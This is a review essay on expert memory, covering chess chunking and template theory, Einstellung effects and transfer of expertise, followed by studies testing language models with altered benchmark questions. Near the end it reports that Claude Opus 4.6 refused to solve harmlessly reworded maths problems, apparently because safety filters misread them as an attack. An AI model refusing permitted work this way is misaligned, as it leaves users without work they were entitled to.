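- White's king has castled and stands behind three pawns, with a rook beside it and a knight in front (6 pieces).
- Black's king has done the same on the other side of the board (6 pieces).
- Two white pawns and two black pawns face each other in the center (4 pieces).
- White's other rook is still in its corner, near two pawns that have not moved (3 pieces).
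- Black's other rook and two pawns match them (3 pieces).

A beginner has to remember 22 pieces and the square each one is on. A master recognizes the same pieces as five groups, each seen hundreds of times before, and has to remember only those five. In Chase and Simon's account, short-term memory holds a label for each group, and the label gives access to the full pattern in long-term memory. A master would therefore not need a larger short-term memory than anyone else.

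Chase and Simon timed the players to find out where one chunk ended and the next began. In a separate task, the players copied a position that stayed in view, glancing back at it whenever they wanted. Two pieces placed after the same glance were seldom more than two seconds apart, while gaps that included a new glance averaged about three seconds. Chase and Simon therefore treated any pause of more than two seconds in the memory task as a boundary between chunks.

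The relationships between pieces supported this rule. Two pieces placed in quick succession tended to defend each other, stand side by side, or share a color or type. When a long pause separated two placements, such links were not much more common than between two pieces picked at random. The pattern of links for short pauses in the memory task also closely matched the pattern for single glances in the copying task (correlation 0.89).

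On one test board, the master put down 23 pieces in five bursts, or chunks, of 8, 4, 5, 3 and 3. That was unusually few chunks for him. On the first set of middle-game positions he averaged 7.7, compared with 5.7 for the Class A player and 5.3 for the beginner. His first chunk on each board averaged 3.8 pieces, compared with 2.6 and 2.4 for the other two players, but his later chunks were hardly bigger than theirs. Chase and Simon had expected the players to differ in the size of their chunks but not the number, so the result only partly fitted their theory.

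Chase and Simon offered two explanations for the extra chunks. The master might have grouped chunks into larger structures, or he might have worked out where some pieces belonged from his knowledge of chess, as de Groot had tried to do with the missing bishop. Toward the end of a board, the players often slowed down and seemed to be deciding where pieces ought to be. Such guessing could raise a score considerably. De Groot had calculated that a person could get more than 44% of the pieces right by always setting out the average position from master games. Chase and Simon tried to exclude guesses from their chunk counts by looking for long pauses followed by errors, but a master's guesses are harder to detect because they are more likely to be right.

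Most of the master's chunks were ordinary. Of the 77 that contained at least two pieces, 47 included a chain of pawns, and more than three quarters belonged to three familiar types. Later estimates of how many chunks a grandmaster knows range from 10,000 to 100,000, comparable to a fluent English speaker's vocabulary.

### The advantage that survives shuffling

The result soon became a standard example in psychology. Charness (1992), in *The impact of chess research on cognitive science*, found that 11 of 14 recent textbooks cited Chase and Simon's work. In the popular version of the finding, experts remember meaningful material better than novices, but the advantage disappears when the material is random.

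The claim that skill makes no difference on scrambled boards is wrong. Gobet and Simon collected 13 experiments in which players saw shuffled boards of at least 20 pieces for no more than ten seconds. The strongest group beat the weakest in 12 of them. If skill made no difference, the strongest group would win at least 12 of 13 about once in 600 tries. The exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment, which had only one master.

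The advantage on shuffled boards is small, which is why earlier researchers missed it. Chess federations rate players on the Elo scale, where a gap of 400 points means the stronger player should score about ten points in every eleven games. Players rated 400 points higher recalled about five more pieces from real positions, but only about one more from shuffled boards. Most of the experiments had too few players to detect a difference of one piece, and researchers took the lack of a significant difference to mean there was none.

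Gobet and Simon also checked whether masters were just guessing more. A player who guesses a lot should put many pieces on the wrong squares. In one experiment, masters misplaced an average of 1.0 pieces on each shuffled board, compared with 3.1 for experts and 3.4 for Class A players. These differences were not statistically significant, but they provide no evidence that masters guessed more.

The chunking theory can explain the small advantage, because some familiar patterns still occur by chance after shuffling. Suppose someone shuffles a position with seven white pawns. The white king lands on its usual castled square once in 64 shuffles, and when it does, a pawn lands directly in front of it 7 times in 63. Both happen on one board in 576. A player who knows 100 pairs as likely as this one will find a familiar pair on about one board in six, while a player who knows 1,000 will find one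 or two per board. Larger groups almost never occur, so the master's advantage is only a piece or two.

In Gobet and Simon's computer simulations, the gain grew more slowly than in this example. Recall of shuffled boards rose with the logarithm of the number of chunks the program had learned, so going from 1,000 chunks to 10,000 helped about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. Chase and Simon's own data contain a further hint, because when their players copied shuffled boards, the pieces they placed after a single glance were often neighbors that defended or attacked each other, even though such pairs were rare on those boards.

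Other possible explanations are that masters have better strategies for odd positions or know the board better. One study found that they were better than novices at judging whether a named square is black or white. Extra time may also bring in other processes. Lories (1987), in *Recall of Random and Non Random Chess Positions*, gave players 60 seconds with each board and found that strong players did better on the random ones too. Lories took this as a sign that they were doing something besides recognizing or building chunks. A minute is long enough to study a board deliberately, so this result is weak evidence about what happens in five seconds.

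The advantage also appears in fields other than chess. In *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, Sala and Gobet (2016) looked for every study that had tested people of different skill on random material from their own field. The material included computer programs with their lines in random order, shuffled musical notes and shuffled sentences about hockey matches. Experts remembered more than less skilled people in 49 of 55 experiments.

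Only some of the studies gave enough detail to measure the size of the effect. Across their 28 samples and 903 participants, the correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41. That is probably too high, because small studies with weak results are less likely to be published. Sala and Gobet estimated that eight such results were missing, and adjusting for them lowered the correlation to 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.41). Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in recall associated with expertise, which is about 17% before the correction and 8% after.

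| Field | Samples | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 5 | 0.69 |
| Games | 11 | 0.42 |
| Programming | 6 | 0.36 |
| Sports | 3 | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Other | 3 | 0.24 (not significant) |

The high figure for music probably reflects the test more than the musicians. In several of the music experiments, people had to recall five notes, each in one of nine positions on the stave. That allows only 59,049 arrangements, and many of them will look like something a musician has played before. A chessboard with 25 pieces can be arranged in far more ways. How much of an expert's advantage remains therefore depends on how thoroughly the researcher has scrambled the material, which varies widely even among materials described as "random".

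### Rival explanations

Psychologists agree that experts recall real positions far better than novices do, but they disagree about why. Masters forget positions less easily than the original chunking theory predicts. Short-term memory is fragile, and according to the theory a player needs about eight seconds to store a new chunk permanently. A master who has looked at a board for only five seconds should therefore forget it when something else demands attention. Gobet's *Expert Memory* (1998) describes a 1976 study in which players waited 30 seconds before rebuilding the position, and some did another task while they waited. Their recall fell by only 6 to 8%. Even finding the best move in a different position reduced recall only slightly. Masters can also look at four or five boards in a row and then rebuild all of them fairly well.

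Gobet and Simon developed template theory to deal with this. In their account, chunks that a player meets very often grow into templates. A template has a fixed core, typically part of a larger pattern of about ten pieces, and open slots for details that vary from game to game. A player who recognizes the template can fill a slot in about a quarter of a second, and the information goes straight into long-term memory, where distraction disrupts it less. The player needs little more than one template per board to remember five boards.

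The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch instead proposed long-term working memory. They argued that experts build mental frameworks in advance, called "retrieval structures", that let them quickly store new information in long-term memory and find it again. People who train themselves to memorize long lists often imagine a route and leave one item at each stop. For a chess master, the framework would be a mental board of 64 squares.

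Gobet objects that filing 32 pieces in five seconds would leave about 0.16 seconds for each, while experts in the other memory tasks that Ericsson studied needed at least a second per item. Shuffled boards are a further problem, because a master who could file each piece on its own square should remember a shuffled board nearly as well as a real one, and masters can't. The theory avoids both objections if the framework stores whole patterns instead of single pieces, but then most of the explanation comes from the patterns, as it does in chunking theory.

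In 1998, Kim Vicente and JoAnne Wang took a different approach. Their constraint attunement hypothesis describes when experts should have an advantage, but doesn't specify the mental processes behind it. A real chess position obeys many constraints, including the number of pieces each side can have, the rules for moving them, and the players' tactics and plans. Experts notice these constraints and use them to narrow down where the pieces could be. The more constraints a position obeys, the larger the experts' advantage can be, and on a fully random board they should have none.

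Experts' small advantage on shuffled boards doesn't necessarily refute Vicente and Wang's hypothesis because, as they pointed out, the usual shuffle isn't fully random. It moves the pieces from a master's game to new squares but keeps the same set of pieces, which is nearly always typical of such games. A strong player might know, for instance, that both queens are usually still on the board after 20 moves. Vicente and Wang therefore proposed a stricter test in which the researcher also picks the pieces at random. Their hypothesis predicts no advantage for experts on these boards, while template theory predicts a small one.

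### A stricter shuffle

Gobet and Waters, in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, ran that test with 36 players, from weak club players to seven grandmasters. They used five kinds of board: real positions, positions with the usual shuffle, and positions in which a computer had randomized a third, two thirds or all of the pieces, changing both what they were and where they stood. A fully randomized board might have three black knights and no white king. Only about one in 34 has exactly one king of each color.

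Each player saw five boards of each kind, for five seconds apiece, and rebuilt them on a computer. The table shows the average percentage of pieces each group placed correctly.

| Group | Real positions | Usual shuffle | Fully randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (7) | 83.7% | 18.3% | 14.8% |
| Masters and experts (12) | 61.3% | 17.0% | 16.3% |
| Stronger club players (10) | 55.1% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
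| Weaker club players (7) | 40.1% | 12.3% | 12.0% |

On the fully randomized boards, recall still rose slightly with skill (a correlation of 0.34), as template theory predicts. With about 25 pieces on a board, the grandmasters placed 3.7 correctly and the weakest group 3.0, though the grandmasters did a little worse than the group just below them. The evidence for the rise looks stronger once age is taken into account, because the better players tended to be older and older players remembered less. Gobet and Waters also found no sign that the stronger players had better general visual memory, tried harder, handled the mouse better or guessed more.

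Gobet and Waters had made their predictions with a computer model of template theory that learned its patterns from master games. They chose four versions, with about 1,000 to 300,000 chunks, whose recall of real positions matched that of the four groups of players. Without further adjustment, those versions predicted recall of the randomized boards fairly well. The largest error was on boards with a third of the pieces randomized, where the model predicted that grandmasters would get 53% right and they got 28%. Some players said they had given up on the whole board and concentrated on one corner or row. When Gobet and Waters restricted the model to two rows, its results moved closer to the players'.

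Vicente and Wang's hypothesis correctly predicted that skill would matter most on real positions, less when a third of the pieces were random, and least on the other boards. It wrongly predicted that skilled players would have no advantage on fully randomized boards, though the advantage found there was less than one piece per board. Gobet also helped to develop the theory that the results favored, so a replication by researchers with no stake in it would be valuable. The experiment did not test long-term working memory.

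The main effect is not in dispute, whichever theory is right. The usual shuffle cut the grandmasters' score from 84% to 18%, so most of what they could remember from a five-second look depended on familiar structure.

### Remembering a position and choosing a move

In de Groot's main research, players had to find a good move, which none of these tests required. He found that masters considered about as many moves as weaker players and looked no further ahead, but were better at picking out the moves worth considering.

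Chunking theory connects the two abilities by supposing that a familiar pattern brings to mind a promising move as well as the positions of the pieces. This idea has some support. Euwe noticed the only winning move while looking at the 22-piece board for five seconds, although his task was just to remember the pieces. But patterns alone don't seem to be enough for strong play. Gobet and a colleague wrote a version of the template program that chose its moves by recognizing patterns, and it played weak chess.

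Players' memory for positions can also decline with age while the quality of their moves stays the same. Charness reports that in his earlier studies, older players remembered positions less well than younger players of the same skill, but solved chess problems just as well.

A low score on shuffled boards is not evidence that masters can't reason about unfamiliar positions, because there is usually nothing to reason about on such a board. It may not have a king for each side. Testing their reasoning would require unfamiliar but playable positions and a score based on the moves they choose.

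## Do human experts still solve problems in situations they have not met?

In 1982, the psychologists Dennis Holding and Robert Reynolds tested chess players on playable positions with the pieces on largely random squares. Each position was a novel configuration, meaning a valid situation in a familiar field that the solver is unlikely to have met before. Players of different strengths rebuilt each position from memory after a brief look, then studied it and chose a move. The stronger players remembered the positions no better than the weaker ones, but they chose better moves.

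The better moves therefore can't have come from a better memory of the starting position. But the stronger players may still have used familiar patterns. Players spend much longer choosing a move than glancing at a board, and by imagining a few moves ahead they may reach a familiar pattern, such as a queen and knight attacking an exposed king. The stronger players may have calculated more accurately, recognized more patterns along the way, or both.

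### Leaving the specialty

Semi-random boards are strange to everyone. A milder test uses ordinary positions that some experts know well and others don't. Serious players concentrate on a few openings (standard ways to start a game), and the choice of opening shapes the position for many moves. *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2009) tested players of similar overall strength who specialized in different openings. The players rebuilt positions and solved problems from inside and outside their specialty.

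Chess players performed about as well inside their specialty as players one standard deviation (200 Elo points) stronger. Chassy and Gobet (2011) write in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* that a grandmaster outside their specialty plays like a master. A master is still about four standard deviations above the average rated player, so the drop does not mean that the grandmaster had been reciting memorized moves.

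In their own openings, the players also looked further ahead along fewer lines, while in other openings they considered more moves in less depth. They seem to have used their knowledge of typical positions to decide which moves to ignore. Both memory and problem solving were worse outside the players' own openings in this experiment, whereas Holding and Reynolds found a difference in problem solving without one in memory. The two results are compatible if players rely on knowledge of typical positions when they have it and otherwise search more widely.

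Some of a chess expert's knowledge applies to only one position. Chassy and Gobet took 76,562 chess games from 2008 and found where a player first departed from the published opening moves in each. Stronger players followed the published moves for longer, and Chassy and Gobet estimate that masters have memorized about 100,000 opening moves. They call this knowledge "compiled search", because it gives a player the results of decades of other people's analysis without repeating the work. The estimate assumes that players who make the published moves remember them, though a strong player could work some of them out. Players also prepare new moves to take opponents beyond what those opponents have memorized.

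### When a familiar solution blocks a better one

Knowing one solution can make it harder to find another. The psychologist Abraham Luchins showed this in 1942 with water-jug problems. Suppose you have jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3 litres and need exactly 100 litres. You can fill the largest jug, then pour off 21 litres once and 3 litres twice. Luchins gave people five problems that this method solves, then problems that also had a shorter solution. With jugs of 23, 49 and 3 litres and a target of 20, for example, the old method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3. More than 80% of people missed the shorter method.

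He then set a problem that only the shorter method could solve. The jugs held 28, 76 and 3 litres, and the target was 25. The old method gives 42, while 28 − 3 gives the answer. Of the people who had practised the old method, 64% failed, compared with 5% of those who had skipped the practice problems.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, looked for the same effect in strong chess players. They used a position with two ways to force checkmate. One is the "smothered mate" that young players learn, which takes five moves here. The attacker sacrifices the queen to lure an enemy piece onto the king's escape square, then checkmates with a knight. The other solution is less familiar but takes only three moves. A second version of the position had one bishop on a different square, which ruled out the smothered mate but not the shorter solution.

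The researchers asked 34 strong players for the shortest win in the first version, and showed 24 weaker players only the second version. They then used the same design for four other problems, asking 36 new strong players and the same weaker players for the best move. The table shows how often each group found the better solution.

| Group | Familiar solution available? | Checkmate problem | Four other problems |
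|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | Yes | 100% | 92% (combined with international masters) |
| International masters | Yes | 50% | See above |
| Masters | Yes | 18% | 69% |
| Candidate masters | Yes | 0% | 35% |
| Class A | No | 63% | 91% |
| Class B | No | 13% | 66% |
| Class C (average players) | No | 0% | 47% |

When a familiar solution was available, the strong players did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker who had no familiar solution to distract them. Every strong player who missed a better solution found it once the researchers removed the familiar one. Having just studied a nearly identical board may have helped them, but the weaker players had not studied one beforehand.

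In the checkmate problem, the strong players all saw the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter one. Those who failed to find it typically looked for eight or nine seconds, about as long as those who succeeded. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes a later experiment that tracked players' eye movements. Players who believed they were looking for alternatives kept attending to information that fitted their first idea.

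A solver may therefore fail a problem that resembles a known one because it can only recall solutions, or because a remembered solution blocks reasoning it could otherwise do. Moving one bishop was enough to distinguish these two causes in the chess players.

The grandmasters were blocked least, so greater knowledge did not make the players more rigid. A third experiment in the 2008 paper tested twelve specialists in one chess opening. A standard plan worked in the first position but failed in the second, where one piece stood on a different square. The researchers expected specialists to know both cases, and all twelve players solved them. The third position kept the obstacle, but other changes made the plan work again. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan, and the other seven players all missed it.

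So the third position separated players who had done equally well on the standard cases. Bilalić and colleagues attribute the difference to more than flexibility, since the grandmasters also judged the alternatives more accurately, which takes knowledge.

### Routine and adaptive expertise

This result fits the distinction that psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki drew in 1986 between routine and adaptive experts. Routine experts are fast and accurate on the kinds of problem they have practised. Adaptive experts also understand why their procedures work, so they can change them or invent new ones when the problem changes.

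If two pupils never make a mistake in written subtraction, ordinary subtraction problems cannot show which is the routine expert and which is the adaptive expert. Both know that when the top digit is too small, you borrow ten from the next column. When asked how long it is from 2:45 to 5:20, the routine expert subtracts 245 from 520 and gets 275, or 2 hours and 75 minutes. The adaptive expert knows that the borrowed unit is now an hour, so borrows 60 minutes and gets 2 hours and 35 minutes.

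The distinction is one of degree, and an expert can adapt to one kind of change and not another. Bilalić and colleagues describe an experiment in which Frensch and Sternberg changed the rules of bridge and had experts and novices play against a computer. Deep changes to the game's structure hurt the experts more than the novices, while changes to its appearance hurt the novices more. The experts' larger drop after the deep changes was a sign of how much they had relied on the old rules, but they still played the altered game better than the novices. Bilalić and colleagues object that a game with new rules is a new game, at which nobody is yet an expert.

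### Scientists outside their own field

Research is a better place than chess to look for adaptive expertise, because scientists regularly face questions that nobody has answered. In *How experts solve a novel problem within their domain of expertise*, Schraagen (1990) had 19 people talk aloud as they planned a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola, with two other colas for comparison. Four were experts in the psychology of the senses. Three were design experts, with at least ten years' experience of designing experiments in other fields. The rest were three graduate students and nine undergraduates.

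The design experts lacked topic knowledge but worked through the problem in much the same order as the sensory experts. They defined the question, chose a type of experiment, filled in the details and checked for flaws. The undergraduates moved between these stages in a pattern that Schraagen could not distinguish from chance. Many of them thought of a television advertisement in which people chose between colas, although that tests which drink people prefer rather than what they taste.

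When the design experts lacked the knowledge they needed, they imagined running the experiment and looked for problems. One imagined giving a participant the first drink and realized that its taste might affect the next one. He suggested a piece of bread, a pause or a neutral drink in between, but didn't know which would work. The design experts imagined running the experiment an average of 3.3 times each, compared with 0.5 times for the sensory experts, who could mostly use methods they already knew. People with a ready method may have less to work out, so more visible working is not always a sign of more expertise.

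The sensory experts also proposed more solutions, averaging 4.2 compared with 3.0 for the design experts and 1.0 for the undergraduates. Two of the sensory experts began by asking whether the complaints about the cola were really about its taste, and listed other possible causes such as detergent left in the bottles. *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design* (Schraagen, 1993) reports that the design experts' solutions were of considerably lower quality than the sensory experts'. It concludes that the form of the design experts' reasoning stayed intact but its content suffered. This conclusion rests on only three design experts, and in the 1990 report Schraagen classified their statements without a second person to check.

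Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, separated general research skill from topic knowledge more systematically. They asked people to explain why we remember things better when we spread our study over time. The participants were four psychologists who specialized in memory, six who worked on social behavior or child development, and 30 undergraduates from various fields. The two groups of psychologists had similar experience, but the memory researchers had published an average of 20 papers on memory, compared with 1.5 for the others.

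Everyone read about two possible explanations and had up to 40 minutes to test them on a computer. They could vary six features of an experiment, such as the delay before the memory test, and the program showed them simulated results. They could use those results to design the next experiment.

Before comparing the groups, Schunn and Anderson classified the skills as general or specific to memory research. General skills included designing experiments around the theories and not mistaking small random differences for real effects. One skill specific to memory research was knowing that results often depend on the type of memory test. The other psychologists matched the memory researchers on the general skills but did no better than the undergraduates on the specific ones.

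The psychologists had much stronger general skills than the undergraduates. All ten psychologists mentioned the theories while designing their first experiment. At any stage of design, 64% of the undergraduates with higher scores in a mathematics admissions test mentioned them, compared with 6% of the other undergraduates. More than a third of the undergraduates based their conclusion about at least one theory entirely on their own opinions or experience, while none of the psychologists did. The two groups of undergraduates differed little in general skills overall, so the psychologists' advantage probably came from research training rather than general ability.

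The general skills weren't always enough to reach the right conclusion. All four memory researchers rejected the explanation contradicted by the simulated results, but far fewer of the other psychologists did. The study had only ten experts, all psychologists, so the finding that the two groups had equal general skills is tentative.

### How far does expertise transfer?

Dinsmore et al. write in the *Journal of Expertise* that experts outside their field may be "intelligent novices" who can still draw on much of what they know, or they may lose their advantage. Which of these happens depends partly on what expertise consists of, which chess researchers have argued about for decades.

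The recognition view builds on Chase and Simon's chunking theory, under which, Gobet notes, learning the patterns takes at least ten years. If expertise consists mostly of such patterns, it should transfer only to situations where they apply. The specialization study supports this, as does a recent study of novices. According to PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development*, the novices' ability to rebuild real positions explained 35% of the differences in their estimated ratings, while planning time and flexibility on puzzles did not predict ratings. This is only a correlation, and playing more chess could improve both memory and results.

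Holding argued instead that chess skill depends mainly on looking ahead and judging the positions that might result. His experiment with Reynolds supports this view, because stronger players chose better moves even where recall gave them no advantage. De Groot had found that masters search no further than weaker players, but Holding replied that de Groot mostly compared grandmasters with candidate masters, who are themselves very strong. Chassy and Gobet report that later studies that included weaker players found that stronger players generally search more. In very complex positions the difference was large, and players sometimes searched ten times as much as in earlier studies.

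Supporters of the recognition view replied in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* that Holding's theory lacks key mechanisms that pattern recognition could supply, such as a way to choose which moves to look at first, since a player can't examine every possible line. In Chassy and Gobet's view, experts rely mostly on recognition when a position is simple or time is short, and search extensively when a position is complex and they have time to think.

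The balance between recognition and general methods probably also varies by field. Schunn and Anderson suggest that recognition matters so much in chess because there are too many possible lines for a person to search. A scientist's problems are new by definition, so scientists can rely less on recognition and more on general methods. But these methods don't carry over to every field. Schunn and Anderson describe an earlier study in which Voss and colleagues asked political scientists, chemists and undergraduates how they would raise Soviet crop production. Like the Soviet specialists, political scientists who knew little about the Soviet Union spent time defining the problem and proposed a few general solutions. The chemists did neither, and their answers resembled the undergraduates'.

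Human experts who can clearly reason also do worse on new cases, so a drop in performance doesn't by itself show that a solver only remembers. Comparing the solver with beginners on the same new cases is more informative. The chemists no longer had a visible advantage over beginners, while Schraagen's design experts still did much better.

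## What do altered and newly written questions show about language models?

To test whether a language model can handle new cases, researchers often change a question the model already answers correctly. This kind of controlled change is called a perturbation. Only some perturbations are meant to change the correct answer.

Suppose a model is given a school quiz question about how many bags a baker needs for 48 rolls if each bag holds 6. The answer is 8. A researcher can reword the question without changing its meaning, for example by giving the size of the bags first and turning the baker into a grocer. A model that reasons should still answer 8, but one that has memorized only the original wording may not. The researcher can also make a small edit that changes the meaning, such as having each bag hold 4 rolls instead of 6. A model that reasons should then answer 12, but one that has memorized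 the original may still answer 8.

Changing a question's meaning is more informative than rewording it, provided the researcher examines the wrong answers as well as counting them. A model that answers 13 has probably made a mistake, but one that answers 8, the answer to the original question, may well be remembering the original. A right answer after rewording shows less, because what Nwadike and colleagues call comprehension also persists when a question is paraphrased.

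Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, edited grade-school problems in 11 languages by changing one number or rewording the text. They tested three small versions of DeepSeek-R1, each on problems it had solved without writing out any steps, since recall is most plausible there. After the number change, the largest version still gave the old answer to 32% of the English problems without written steps and 20% with them. After rewording, it got 81% right without steps and 99% with them.

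The 32% and 20% figures probably overstate recall. The model had ten attempts at each question, and a question counted if any attempt matched the old answer. About a tenth of the edits also didn't change the correct answer.

### Why a lower score is ambiguous

Many studies report only how far the total score falls, but memorized answers and harder questions can produce the same drop. Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 arithmetic questions right, but only 70 out of 100 altered versions. It may be able to work out 70 questions in either set and have memorized the answers to 20 more of the originals. Or it may have memorized nothing, and the new numbers turned 20 easy problems like 48 ÷ 6 into harder ones like 468 ÷ 13.

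Testing pupils who have seen neither set would help show whether the altered questions are harder. If the pupils score 80 on both, the altered questions are no harder for them, and memory becomes the more likely explanation for the model's fall. If they drop from 80 to 60, added difficulty could explain all of the model's fall, and if they drop to 70, about half. This assumes that the changes add as much difficulty for a model as for pupils. But long numbers, for example, are no trouble for a pupil with a calculator and can cause errors in a model that has to do the arithmetic itself.

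### New versions of school mathematics

In 2024 the company Scale AI paid people to write new questions instead of editing existing ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting set, GSM1k. Its 1,205 problems match the style and difficulty of the public benchmark GSM8K, and the company initially kept them private. Fourteen people who tried both sets solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 GSM1k problems in the same time, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

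Some models still did up to 8% worse on GSM1k. The gap tended to be larger for models that assigned a high probability to the exact text of GSM8K, which suggests memorization. But the strongest models of the time scored about the same on both sets, and even models with scores inflated by contamination could solve problems they had never seen. Phi-2, a small model that did 6% worse on GSM1k, still solved more than half of its problems.

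Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) were much harsher in *GSM-Symbolic*, suggesting that current models could not reason logically and were imitating steps from their training data. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, filled each template with new names and numbers 50 times, and gave the 5,000 variants to 25 models. Most models did worse on the variants than on the originals, and new numbers hurt more than new names. In a separate test, adding one clause that looked relevant but wasn't cut accuracy by up to 65%.

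Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the main comparison on 20 of those models. For each one they estimated an equation of this form:

log-odds of a right answer = a + b × altered + c × γ + u

Here "altered" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. The term γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in the question, which is roughly their total number of digits. The term u is the difficulty of the template, and including it prevents 50 variants of one hard problem from counting as 50 independent failures. With these accounted for, b is the effect of the alteration itself.

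Even without γ in the equation, b was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to match them. After adjusting for this difference, b was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases. So part of the original finding had the same flaw as the invented example above.

The reanalysis doesn't rule out a drop in the other models, because with only 100 original questions, a real fall of a few points can easily fail to reach statistical significance. Długosz and colleagues also left out OpenAI's models and the questions with an irrelevant clause.

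Later models handle such edits better, but the edits can still lower their accuracy. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), which covers the same 100 problems, distracting context made only GPT-4o-mini collapse, and stronger models were largely unaffected by changes of format and wording. In *GSM-SEM* (2026), accuracy still fell when researchers changed the story around a problem but kept the numbers and calculations. The models in that test, all older than today's best, included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and some from the GPT-5 series.

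### When the old method no longer works

A model may have memorized a method rather than an answer. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by editing 279 hard competition problems in two ways. Simple edits changed the answer but left the original method usable, while hard edits made that method fail with as few changes to the wording as possible.

In one of the problems, three of ten people around a table are chosen at random, and the task is to find the chance that they sit side by side. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 10 are sets of neighbors, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people speak in a set order, and the first speaker must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. Of the 720 ordered choices, 20 work (ten possible middle seats, with the neighbors in either order), so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes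 reduced the new problem to the old one and answered 1/12. Luchins saw people do the same with his water-jug problems.

| Model | Original problems | Simple edits | Hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The last column can't be read as a measure of memorization, because Huang and colleagues made the hard versions harder on purpose. They therefore read 20 errors from each of two models and attributed 8 of o1-mini's (40%) and 5 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorization.

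Their data include a cleaner comparison for an older model, MetaMath-13B. Some of the 279 problems came from the benchmark's published training set and the rest from its test set. After simple edits, the model's accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training problems but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on the test problems. The editors followed the same rules for both sets, so added difficulty can hardly explain why only the training score fell.

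### Taking away the right option

Most hazard benchmarks are not about arithmetic, and changing a number in a biology question may produce nonsense. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) proposed replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers", an edit that works on almost any multiple-choice question. A model that has only learned to link the question with its correct option can no longer pick that option, and must reject all the others to answer correctly.

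Accuracy fell by an average of 57% on the general exam MMLU and by 50% on a private set of university entrance questions. We would expect contamination to cause a larger fall on the public exam. On MMLU in English, o3-mini's accuracy fell from 89% to 65%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 66% to 9%.

Guessing among four options would give 25%, so that 9% suggests that missing knowledge wasn't the only problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo must have been avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues think models learn in training that "none of the others" is rarely correct, and they count this as reliance on memory. This habit is a kind of memory, but it concerns exam formats and reveals little about whether a model understands the subject.

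Students also do worse on "none of the above" questions. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, cite earlier research in which students' average score fell by about a third, from 0.614 to 0.418. In their own tests of 28 models, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell by a similar proportion, from 90.1% to 60.3%. They then trained the small model Llama 3 8B on questions in this format. Its score on them rose from 28.5% to as much as 57.7%, while its score on ordinary questions barely changed. The model apparently already knew much of the material but had not learned when to choose "none of the above."

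The edit can also make a question ambiguous. If "a fetus" is the right answer and a researcher removes it, "an embryo" becomes a reasonable choice. Tam and colleagues judged that only about half to three quarters of MMLU questions were suitable for the edit, depending on the subject, whereas Sánchez Salido and colleagues kept about 95% of them. Some of the 57% fall probably comes from questions that no longer had a clear answer.

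*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the hazardous fields. It replaced the correct answer to 100 medical exam questions with "none of the other answers", then kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this option was truly correct. Accuracy fell least for the two models trained to reason at length, from 92.6% to 83.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 95.6% to 79.4% for o3-mini. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 80.9% to 42.6%. With only 68 questions and no human comparison, the results don't show how much of the fall was due to memory and how much to the awkward format.

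### The same problem in disguise

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, avoided changing the difficulty of the mathematics by altering only the text. They took problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American competition for school pupils, and applied 13 reversible transformations:

- Three replace or pad words, for example by writing "not not" before a number or swapping words for their opposites and supplying a key.
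- Three interleave the problem with a second one, by lines, words or single characters.
- Three reverse the order of the sentences, the words, or the letters within each word.
- Four lay the text out in a grid, for example down one column and up the next.

"Find the sum of 12 and 30" becomes "30 and 12 of sum the Find" when the word order is reversed, and "dniF eht mus fo 21 dna 03" when the letters within each word are reversed. Each problem came with the rule for undoing the change and an instruction to restore the text before solving it, except for the problems with double negatives, which need no decoding.

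Averaged over the transformations, accuracy fell by only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the strongest models, but by 47% and 53% for the open-weight models Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to process the strange text. Golikov and colleagues suspect its safety filters wrongly flagged the text as an attack. Judged by the average drop alone, Claude Opus 4.6, also one of the strongest models, would look comparable to Nemotron-7B, one of the smallest.

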